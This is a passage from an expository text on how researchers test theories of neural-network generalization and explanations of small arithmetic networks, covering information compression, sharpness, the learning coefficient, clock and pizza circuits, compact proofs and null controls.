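| Weight $w$ | Measured information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
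| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls, even though the neuron's exact output determines $x$ at every weight in the table. Unlike tanh, ReLU doesn't level off for large positive inputs, and when Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression disappeared from the hidden layers.

They also tested whether sampling noise causes compression and whether compression improves generalization. Tanh networks compressed just as much under full-batch training, which has no sampling noise. Tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data compressed and still overfitted, while some linear networks generalized well without compressing. In another linear network, 70 of the 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task. Information about those 70 fell while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase, and total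 information about the input did not fall.

*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) recounts the exchange on the conference's public review site. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe's team tried two other estimators and still found no compression, but a third group, using a new estimator, found it in Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's example.

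Later measurements gave the defenders some support. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the estimate to the activations and found compression without saturation, though the amount varied widely with the starting weights. Only compression in the last layer correlated positively with generalization. Darlow and Storkey (2020), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, replaced bins with trained decoders and reported compression in modern image networks with ReLU-family activations.

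Lorenzen and colleagues changed the network so that they could calculate the information exactly instead of estimating it. They rounded activations to 8 bits during training, which limited each neuron to at most 256 possible values. The output layer compressed in every experiment. With tanh, the last hidden layer compressed too, but with ReLU no hidden layer did on the original task. They concluded that both sides of the dispute were partly right. Larger networks lost almost no information even with rounding, so the exact measurement was uninformative for them.

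Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, went further and used neurons with only two possible values. They trained 375 networks and analysed only layers small enough for a reliable estimate. Most networks compressed, usually by at least a quarter of the peak value, but more compressed networks did not consistently generalize better. Compression therefore occurs in some networks, but there is much less support for the claim that first drew interest to it, that it explains generalization.

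### Measures meant to predict generalization

Sharpness is another candidate explanation. A network in a flat part of the loss landscape is supposed to generalize well because small changes to its weights hardly affect the loss. In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that sharpness can change even when the network computes the same function.

Sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalizes, because networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. In the earlier two-layer linear network with one mode of strength 4, any $a$ and $b$ whose product is 4 minimize the loss, and the sharpness there is $a^2 + b^2$. With $a = b = 2$ the sharpness is 8, as before. With $a = 20$ and $b = 0.2$ it is 400.04, although the network computes the same function. ReLU neurons can be rescaled in the same way, since multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its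 outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's output.

It might still be a good predictor for networks that people actually train, because ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary rescalings. In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested this on more than 10,000 image networks. They varied the training settings systematically and checked whether each of about 40 measures ranked the networks by how well they generalized. Several measures based on sharpness did best, while many based on the size of the weights did poorly.

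Such rankings are averages, which can hide a severe failure on one hyperparameter. Suppose a measure correctly orders 95 per cent of the pairs of networks that differ only in learning rate, and does equally well for batch size, weight decay and width, but correctly orders only 10 per cent of the pairs that differ only in depth. Its average is 78 per cent, yet an engineer choosing a depth would do much better by reversing the measure's ranking. The failure also counts against the theory behind the measure, because a real cause of generalization should not reverse its effect when depth varies.

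In 2020 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues reanalysed this kind of experiment and argued that researchers should judge a measure by the setting where it performs worst. None of the measures they tested was reliable by that standard.

Researchers have also tried to repair the definition with adaptive sharpness, which adjusts for the size of each weight so that rescalings like the one above do not affect it. In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several versions, mostly on transformers, and found that adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. It varied with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalization in some experiments and hurt it in others. Sharper networks sometimes did better on data unlike the training data.

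### SETOL and the spectra of weight matrices

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a measure that requires no data. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ describe how strongly the layer stretches different input directions. In well-trained networks, the density of the large eigenvalues $\lambda$ often falls off roughly as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. Martin and Mahoney associate values of $\alpha$ near 2 with the best generalization.

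In 2021 they found another case in which pooled results mislead, this time in networks from a public contest on predicting generalization. Among networks of the same depth, $\alpha$ ranked models well, but it ranked them poorly when all depths were pooled. Measures of the overall size of the weights ranked models well in the pooled set but poorly among networks of the same depth.

In *SETOL*, short for "semi-empirical theory of learning", Martin and Hinrichs (2025) try to explain why $\alpha$ works. They borrow the term "semi-empirical" from nuclear physics and chemistry, where theorists derived the form of an equation from a simplified model and took some of its numbers from experiment. Chemists fitted such numbers to one set of molecules and successfully applied them to others, and decades later theorists calculated them from first principles.

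The derivation treats a trained layer as a "teacher" and considers random "student" matrices that resemble it. The layer's quality depends on how well the students' outputs agree with the teacher's on average. For very large matrices, this average is given by a formula that uses only the layer's eigenvalues. To derive the formula, Martin and Hinrichs assume that they can treat each layer separately and replace some difficult averages with simpler ones. They also assume that the part of the layer that generalizes lies in the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and that in an ideal layer those eigenvalues multiply to 1.

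The last assumption is useful because it can be checked. Martin and Hinrichs report excellent agreement with their key assumptions in a three-layer perceptron. In one test, they discard the directions with small eigenvalues and measure the effect on error. They also report that layers with $\alpha$ near 2 come close to satisfying the product condition, in both the perceptron and large published networks. That result could have come out otherwise, so it supports the derivation. But $\alpha$ and the product are computed from the same eigenvalues, so their agreement doesn't show that either one predicts generalization. The derivation also came after the pattern it explains, so the pattern can't be used to test it.

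Most of the evidence for $\alpha$ comes from Martin and his collaborators, and other work gives reason for caution. In 2024 Vignesh Kothapalli and colleagues showed that a two-layer network can acquire this kind of spectrum in a few large steps of full-batch training, so a low $\alpha$ may partly reflect a high learning rate, as adaptive sharpness does.

Rescaling individual neurons also changes $\alpha$, although multiplying a whole layer by 10 does not. In a random ReLU layer with many more inputs than neurons, the neurons' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular. Multiplying the incoming weights of neuron $i$ by $c_i$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c_i$ therefore makes the large eigenvalues roughly proportional to $c_i^2$. Choosing suitable values of $c_i$ can give an untrained network any $\alpha$ without changing its outputs. This doesn't refute SETOL, which concerns the weights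 that ordinary training produces, but it means that $\alpha$ depends partly on how the network was trained.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory offers a measure of complexity that, in principle, doesn't have this problem. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian learning, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of choosing one set. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the theory to individual trained networks.

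Around a minimum $w^*$ of the loss, consider all nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be their volume. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume, usually as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases the formula also includes a power of $-\log\varepsilon$.) For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the weights within tolerance run from $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $V = 2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. For the loss $w^4$, $V = 2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. If the tolerance becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first range shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. A lower $\lambda$ means that more weights do almost equally well, so it takes fewer bits to specify one of them.

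If a network has $d$ weights and its loss curves upwards in every direction, $\lambda = d/2$, which depends only on the number of weights. Networks are usually "singular", meaning that some changes to the weights leave the function unchanged, which makes $\lambda$ smaller. In the two-weight linear network above, the minima form a curve along which $ab = 4$. Only one direction away from this curve raises the loss, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1. $\lambda$ is the same at $a = b = 2$ and at $a = 20$, $b = 0.2$, although the sharpness is 50 times greater at the second point. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of variables alters $\lambda$.

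The coefficient matters because of Watanabe's formula for the free energy, which determines how much probability a Bayesian learner gives to a region of weights after $n$ examples:

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \ln n.$$

The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.101 and $\lambda = 5$, and another has a loss of 0.100 and $\lambda = 10$. The first region, which is simpler, gets more probability until the dataset reaches about 55,000 examples. After that, the more accurate region gets more.

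Nobody can measure $V(\varepsilon)$ directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead start from the trained weights and let them wander, using gradient steps with added noise and a restraining pull back to $w^*$. They record how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\left[\,\overline{L(w)} - L(w^*)\right].$$

For a single weight, ignoring the restraint, an ideal sampler gives exactly 1/2 for the loss $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$.

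They calibrated the estimator on deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have derived exact coefficients, and report that it was accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They then applied it to ResNet18, an image network. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy. This fits the theory, but the evidence has the same weakness as the early results on sharpness, because the training settings changed along with the coefficient.

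The calibration doesn't guarantee that the estimator works elsewhere. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees that the sampler converges, and that it is hard to tell whether it has converged without known answers. The sampler's settings also need tuning. If a researcher tunes them until the estimates look plausible, the estimates no longer test her expectations.

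### Does the evidence support singular learning theory?

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the experiments don't validate the theory itself, though he accepts the theorems and admires many of the experiments. The theorems hold for a fixed network as the number of examples goes to infinity. In the worst case, the number of examples needed for the formula to become accurate grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights, which is very large in real networks.

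He also objects that the theory requires exact singularities. For example, the true coefficient for the loss $w^4 + 0.001w^2$ is 1/2, because the second term dominates very close to zero. But with 50,000 examples, a perfect sampler would return about 0.26, close to the coefficient for $w^4$, because the second term hardly matters at that scale. With a billion examples, it would return about 0.49. The estimate at 50,000 examples is a useful description of the loss, but it isn't the coefficient in Watanabe's theorem.

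Vaintrob prefers to call the estimated quantity a heat capacity, the physics term for how strongly a system's energy responds to temperature. That meaning holds whether or not a singularity explains the quantity. He gives two cases in which he thinks the singular explanation fails. In the first, a network learns modular addition (addition on a clock face). Mean-field theory, a different approximation, predicts the network's free energy, and the main term comes from many neurons sampling their weights from a shared distribution. The second case is learning to write a matrix as a product of two others. The singular explanation would apply if some of the matrix's singular values were exactly zero and the rest were clearly larger. In real weight matrices they shrink gradually, and Vaintrob says that the singular prediction then gets even how fast the free energy grows wrong. He left most of the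 calculations for the second case out of the post, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

Lau and colleagues' earlier paper supports two replies to Vaintrob. The first is that the estimator has passed tests against exact answers on deep linear networks of realistic size. This addresses doubts about the sampler but not Vaintrob's objection, because deep linear networks have exact singularities by construction. The better reply is that the estimator is informative even outside the limit, because a solution is simple in a straightforward sense if small random changes to its weights barely raise the loss. Vaintrob would agree with this, but it supports only the measurement, not the singular explanation of it.

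Measuring $\hat\lambda$ as the number of examples grows could distinguish the two readings. If a singularity controls the result, $\hat\lambda$ should settle at a constant. In the example with $w^4 + 0.001w^2$, it keeps drifting from 0.26 towards 0.5. Vaintrob reports that in the cases of interest $\hat\lambda$ doesn't settle in the way the theory predicts. Showing that $\hat\lambda$ does settle, over a wide range, would be much better evidence for the theory than another correlation between $\hat\lambda$ and test accuracy.

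### A validation procedure

A theorist who has a new measure of complexity and a theory of why it should predict generalization should first test the measure on cases where she already knows the answer. Nothnagel and Geiger tested their entropy estimator on 1,000 samples of $D$ independent coin tosses, which have a true entropy of $D$ bits if the coins are fair. The estimates began to fall short at about seven coins and could never exceed $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, so the estimator would miss at least half of the entropy of 20 fair coins. *Exact Algebraic Computation* supplies new test cases for the learning coefficient, because its algorithm finds the exact value for any polynomial in two variables. Some test cases should also break the theory's assumptions slightly, as the small $w^2$ term did, because real networks will break them too.

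A constraint can reveal wrong estimates even when nobody knows the correct values. For example, a later layer cannot contain more information about the label than an earlier one, because it receives everything through the earlier one. When Lorenzen and colleagues used 30 bins to estimate this information in a ReLU network, the results violated the constraint, which showed that the estimates were wrong.

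Next she should change the estimator. If 30, 100 and 256 bins give different results for the same network, her measurement depends partly on the number of bins. Agreement between estimators is informative only if they would fail in different ways. Saxe's team got similar results from bins and from a smoother method, but both methods in effect add noise to activations that have none in the real network. The agreement makes a computational error less likely, but it can't show that adding noise was reasonable.

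She should then rewrite the network without changing its function and measure it again. Even a quantity that is invariant in theory needs this test, because its estimator may not be. The sampler for the learning coefficient takes gradient steps, so, like gradient descent, it becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds a threshold. With 50,000 examples and a sampling step size of $10^{-5}$, that threshold is about 87. The sampler is stable at $a = b = 2$, where the sharpness is 8, and unstable at $a = 20$, $b = 0.2$, where it is 400, even though the true coefficient is the same at both points. If her measure fails this check, she can look for an invariant version or restrict her claim to networks trained the same way.

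None of these checks shows that the quantity causes anything. To test that, the researcher has to intervene, changing the quantity while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Full-batch training was such an intervention. It removed the noise that was supposed to cause compression, and the compression remained. Interventions on sharpness are harder to interpret. Sharpness-aware minimization, which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a network to have low loss at nearby weights too, and it often improves test accuracy. But in 2023 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues found two-layer networks for which some of the flattest solutions generalized badly, while the method still found solutions that generalized well. Low sharpness alone cannot explain the good generalization in those networks, so the method must also be changing something else.

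## Deciding between rival explanations of one small network

The learning coefficient summarizes a whole network in one number. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want more detail, so they look inside trained networks for the components and algorithms that produce their behaviour. Some of their most complete results concern small networks that learn arithmetic, because the task has an exact mathematical description. Even so, teams have published different explanations of similar arithmetic networks, each supported by experiments.

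### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the rest. It got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement called grokking.

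They concluded that the network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is a frequency. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, and a full turn takes care of subtracting 113. The embedding table converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of their angles. The middle layers combine these using identities from school trigonometry, such as

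$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high at some frequencies scores low at others.

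Several observations support this explanation. The embedding table has significant content at only six frequencies, and the later layers use five of them. Cosines of the predicted form account for 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 closely follow a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues also used ablation, removing or replacing part of the network's activity to see what changes. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines from the hidden activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

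### Clocks and pizzas

These results support the first and last steps of the algorithm better than the middle one. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that networks with the same circular embeddings can combine them in two ways, which *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) summarizes. A "clock" network adds the angles, which requires multiplying entries of the two embeddings. A "pizza" network adds the two points on the circle as vectors:

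$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result points along half the total angle, or exactly opposite, and later layers can double that angle to recover $w(a+b)$. But the result's length depends on $a-b$. If the two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, they almost cancel, and the network has to rely on its other frequencies.

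The dependence of the scores on $a-b$ can distinguish a clock from a pizza network, and Zhong and colleagues defined a metric for it called distance irrelevance. Another metric, gradient symmetricity, measures whether the scores respond in the same way to both embeddings, as they must if the network uses only their sum. In an ideal pizza network, each frequency contributes $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b-c))$ to the score, so cosines of the clock's form would account for only $8/\pi^2$, or 81 per cent, of the variance in the scores. Nanda and colleagues measured 95 per cent, which is closer to what a clock would give. An ablation that keeps only the main frequencies can't distinguish the two, because either kind of network should still work.

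### Representations and cosets

The numbers from 0 to 112 with addition modulo 113 form a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The six ways to reorder three cards form another group. Here $ab$ means doing $b$ first and then $a$, and the order matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on several groups. Their main example was the 120 ways to reorder five cards. The network receives two reorderings and has to output the single reordering with the same effect as doing one and then the other.

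Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks by representations, which turn group elements into matrices. Every reordering of three cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle with corners labelled 1, 2 and 3, and so to a 2 × 2 matrix. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Here it is 2 for leaving the triangle as it is, −1 for the other two rotations and 0 for the three reflections. In their account, the network looks up the matrices of $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace of the matrix for $abc^{-1}$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The right answer scores 2 and the others score 0 or −1. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the circle algorithm is a special case.

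Dashiell Stander and colleagues used cosets to explain similar networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and its cosets are blocks of equal size that together make up the whole group. For example, two of the six reorderings of three cards leave card 3 in place, and these two form a subgroup. It has three cosets of two reorderings each, one for each place that card 3 can be sent.

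In the coset explanation, each neuron tests whether $ab$ belongs to one such block. To build a neuron for "card 3 goes to place 1", we give the three places the numbers −1, 0 and 1. The neuron's weight for $a$ is the number of the place whose card $a$ moves to place 1. Its weight for $b$ is minus the number of the place where $b$ puts card 3. The weights cancel exactly when the two places are the same, which is when $ab$ sends card 3 to place 1. If their sum is positive, $ab$ sends card 3 elsewhere, so the neuron raises the scores of the four reorderings that do this and lowers the other two. With enough such neurons, only the correct reordering gets the top score.

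### Evidence that cannot decide

That neuron also fits the representation explanation. Since −1, 0 and 1 add up to zero, its weights are combinations of the entries of the triangle matrices. The same applies to five cards. Chughtai and colleagues found that the embeddings had rank 17 out of a possible 120. Sixteen dimensions came from a representation by 4 × 4 matrices, and one came from the "sign", which records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Such coset neurons would occupy the same sixteen dimensions, so neither the low rank nor the result of ablating everything outside those dimensions favours one explanation over the other.

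Stander and colleagues also intervened on their networks and got results consistent with the coset algorithm. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Those networks cannot be using the coset algorithm, because 53 is prime and the group's only subgroups are therefore {0} and the whole group.

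| Intervention | Accuracy, five cards | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction in both groups, so the interventions are not evidence for cosets in particular. The formula $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = (u + |u|)/2$ explains two of the rows. In the circuits that Wu and colleagues describe, the $u/2$ terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, leaving only the $|u|/2$ terms. Reversing both signs leaves $|u|$ unchanged, and replacing the ReLU with $|u|$ only doubles those terms. Any algorithm with this cancellation would give the same two results.

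The explanations make some different predictions about the weights. The coset explanation predicts repeated values. For five cards, a neuron's 120 weights for $a$ should typically take only about five values. The single-representation explanation predicts that those weights average zero, unless the representation is the trivial one, which sends every element to 1. Neither property implies the other. Weights of 0, 1 and 2 for the three places would be constant on cosets but would not average zero. The traces of the triangle matrices come from a single representation but are not constant on the cosets of any subgroup larger than one element.

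Wu and colleagues found that all their networks approximately fit both descriptions, so the two explanations are compatible at the level of single neurons. Neither had explained how the neurons together compute the product.

### Compact proofs

A stricter test is whether an explanation helps prove how accurate the network is. A researcher can establish a small network's exact accuracy without understanding it, by running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed that a good explanation should make it possible to guarantee the network's accuracy with less computation, while keeping the guarantee tight, meaning close to the true accuracy.

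Checking the addition network by brute force means running it on all 12,769 input pairs. Suppose a researcher instead builds an idealized clock with five equally weighted frequencies. Its scores depend only on $a+b-c$, so checking one pair covers all of them. The right answer always scores 5 and the closest wrong answer about 2.6, a lead of about 2.4. She then uses the real network's weights to bound how far its scores can differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the difference is too small to erase that lead, the real network must be right. She has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves open, so a vague explanation gives a weak guarantee.

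Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks give a number about 3.4 times more attention for every increase of 1, and copy the number they attend to. The team compared 102 proof strategies, including these four.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
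|---|---|---|
| Brute force | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Splits the network into three paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding errors | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Some of the proofs that took the least computation replaced one part of the network with a very simple matrix. They gave tighter guarantees for networks in which that part was nearly that simple. The guarantee therefore depends partly on how well the explanation fits, which is necessary for the test to work.

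The main obstacle was small errors with no known structure. The matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suggest relaxing the worst-case requirement and using heuristic estimates like those described earlier.

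### Proofs for the card networks

Wu and colleagues applied this test to 100 networks trained on the 120 reorderings of five cards, which give 14,400 pairs. Their program for the coset explanation guaranteed an accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. The explanation requires the two weights to cancel at the right time, but it doesn't specify the numbers for the places or how much each neuron should change each score. It also doesn't cover the bias, a constant added to each score, which is large in these networks. The representation explanation also gave no useful guarantee, because it doesn't specify how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

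They then found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The neurons form complete sets, with at least one neuron for every combination of card and place, and all of them use the same numbers for the places. For three cards, a set needs nine neurons. Suppose each neuron adds a third of its activation to the scores of the four reorderings it favours and subtracts two thirds from the other two. The right answer then scores 4/3, and every wrong answer scores 1/3 or less. Because a complete set works the same way for every pair, checking one pair proves this for all 36.

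For five cards, the program based on complete sets took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was near 100 per cent for roughly half the networks and 0 for most of the others. It was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks.

Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gaps in their understanding by trying and failing to prove good guarantees. In some of these failures, different neurons in a set used different numbers for the places, and these networks also had higher loss and larger weights. In others, some combinations of card and place were missing. The 55 networks with neither fault had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent.

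Complete sets also explain an older observation. The group of five-card reorderings has two similar representations by 4 × 4 matrices, but Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one much more often than the other. The smallest complete set needs 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rare one. Across all the representations, networks more often learn those whose smallest complete set has fewer neurons, and matrix size does not predict the order. This is good evidence because Wu and colleagues found the sets by examining weights, without using data on how often networks learn each representation.

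Both earlier explanations describe the neurons correctly, and the guarantees of zero do not refute them. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have built unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions into their coset program. The proofs support the combined explanation for about half the networks and leave the rest partly unexplained.

### One description of modular addition

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) explains both clocks and pizzas in terms of approximate cosets. A prime modulus has no useful exact cosets, but in a network that adds modulo 59, a neuron with frequency 15 repeats its response every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers, so if it responds strongly to $a$, it also responds strongly to $a+4$ and $a-4$. Each group of neurons therefore narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several groups together identify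 it. This is similar to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine the number modulo 15.

The pattern looks the same in a clock network and a pizza network. The abstract description therefore covers both, but it doesn't predict whether the scores depend on $a-b$. A researcher who wants to know which pairs give a network trouble still has to distinguish clocks from pizzas. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) instead studies how training produces these features from random weights, and attributes this to a "lottery ticket" mechanism in which some features start with an advantage.

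### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, a weaker but more widely applicable test. An explanation of a network implies that some of its activations can be swapped between inputs. If the hidden neurons carry only the sine and cosine of $w(a+b)$, then their activations for 100 + 50 should work just as well for 20 + 17, since both sums equal 37 modulo 113. The researcher makes many random replacements that the explanation permits and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

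This replacement should leave a clock network's scores unchanged. It would change a pizza network's scores because it changes $a-b$, but the right answer might still have the highest score, so a researcher who measured only accuracy could miss the difference.

Causal scrubbing tests only the replacements that the explanation permits. An explanation that permits none passes automatically, and two explanations that permit the same replacements get the same result. Causal scrubbing also averages performance over a sample, so errors can cancel and rare failures can go unnoticed. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", in which the unexplained parts take the values that do the most damage. A proof therefore rules out rare failures, but it may reject a good explanation because of a worst case that never occurs.

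### Does a short proof measure understanding?

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) compares ways of judging explanations and rates compact proofs well because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity. But the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee also depend on the skill of whoever writes it. In experiments by Gross and colleagues, a better way of adding up errors raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent, with the same explanation of the network and about the same amount of computation to check the proof.

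A correct explanation might also have no short proof. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up across layers. If so, a researcher could understand everything that matters about a network and still be unable to guarantee its accuracy without a long proof. They also acknowledge that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights, though Wu and colleagues' failed proofs did lead to some.

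These objections mostly concern failed proofs. A proof succeeds only if the real network is close enough to the idealized one to give the same answers, so it can't succeed through luck or a lenient choice of test. A good guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one is only weak evidence against it.

### Beyond toy networks

Researchers have had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder describes the activations in many layers of a network as sums of a small number of learned features. The proposed proof bounds the error of this description layer by layer. If a layer can magnify differences by a factor of $K$, the bound on the error after it is $K$ times the previous bound, plus any new error. With $K = 2$ and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound after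 ten layers is about 10.

Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. In a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the feature with the largest effect on a neuron supplied, on average, only 30 per cent of the features' total effect on it. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this share to 80 per cent but made its reconstruction about 20 per cent worse. The method gives useful bounds only for single layers of one type, not for the whole model. In mid-2026, compact proofs of a whole network's accuracy were still limited to toy tasks.

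### Steps for choosing between two explanations

A researcher with two explanations of a network should first turn each into a set of weights and run the resulting idealized network. She has to choose a value for every weight, so she will discover what each explanation leaves unspecified. If her choice of those values affects accuracy, she should look for the corresponding values in the real network.

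She should then list what each explanation predicts and cross out anything both predict. For the card networks, this removes high accuracy, low-rank embeddings and most of the ablation results. If the remaining predictions of both explanations come true, as they did for the single neurons, she should consider whether the two are parts of a larger explanation.

Before relying on an intervention, a researcher should try it on a network where one explanation cannot be true, as Wu and colleagues did with addition modulo 53. She also needs many networks trained from different random weights, because Chughtai and colleagues found that which representations a network learns, and in what order, varies from run to run. With only one network, Wu and colleagues might have concluded that complete sets explain every case or none.

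If the network is small enough, a researcher can finish by trying to prove a guarantee from each explanation, putting similar effort into each proof and keeping the same limit on computation. When a proof fails, she can replace the real weights with idealized ones, one type at a time, and measure how the loss changes. If the loss changes a lot, she can re-examine the part of the explanation that describes those weights. If it hardly changes, the problem may be the proof's worst-case assumptions.

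## Controls for explanations of large models

A researcher can run a small arithmetic network on every input and can sometimes turn her explanation into a compact proof of the network's accuracy. Neither is feasible for a large language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, so she can test only a sample. The model also has so many components that some will fit almost any hypothesis by chance. She therefore needs controls, which repeat an analysis in cases where the explanation ought to fail.

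### A thousand inert components

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 neurons to find out which respond to sarcasm, and none do. If her test has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, she should expect 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false positives. The chance of at least one is over 99.99 per cent.

She can filter out false positives by testing the ten hits again on fresh data. On average, only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 of them will pass by chance, so a neuron that passes both tests deserves attention. But she will also miss more real effects. If each test detects a real sarcasm neuron 80 per cent of the time, both tests together detect it only 64 per cent of the time. She could instead test once with a stricter threshold. A false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent per neuron gives 0.01 expected false hits among the 1,000.

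*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known neuroscience study. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. When they analysed the scans with a method common at the time, without correcting for the number of tests, parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond. The 2025 paper reproduces this mistake with a copy of BERT that has random weights. It correlates many components of the model's activations with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and some of the correlations pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

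Testing on fresh data protects only against chance results. If the sarcastic sentences in the researcher's collection contain more exclamation marks than the others, a neuron that responds to exclamation marks will pass the test for sarcasm every time she draws new sentences from that collection.

### Random weights as a null control

A null control repeats the measurement in a case where the claimed structure is known to be absent. For a claim about what a network has learned, the obvious choice is a network with the same architecture and random weights.

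In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues used this control on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Some methods passed because their maps changed. The maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed even when the layers closest to the output were random. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced similar pictures. The maps that barely changed therefore mostly showed the outlines of objects and revealed little about how the classifier reached its decision.

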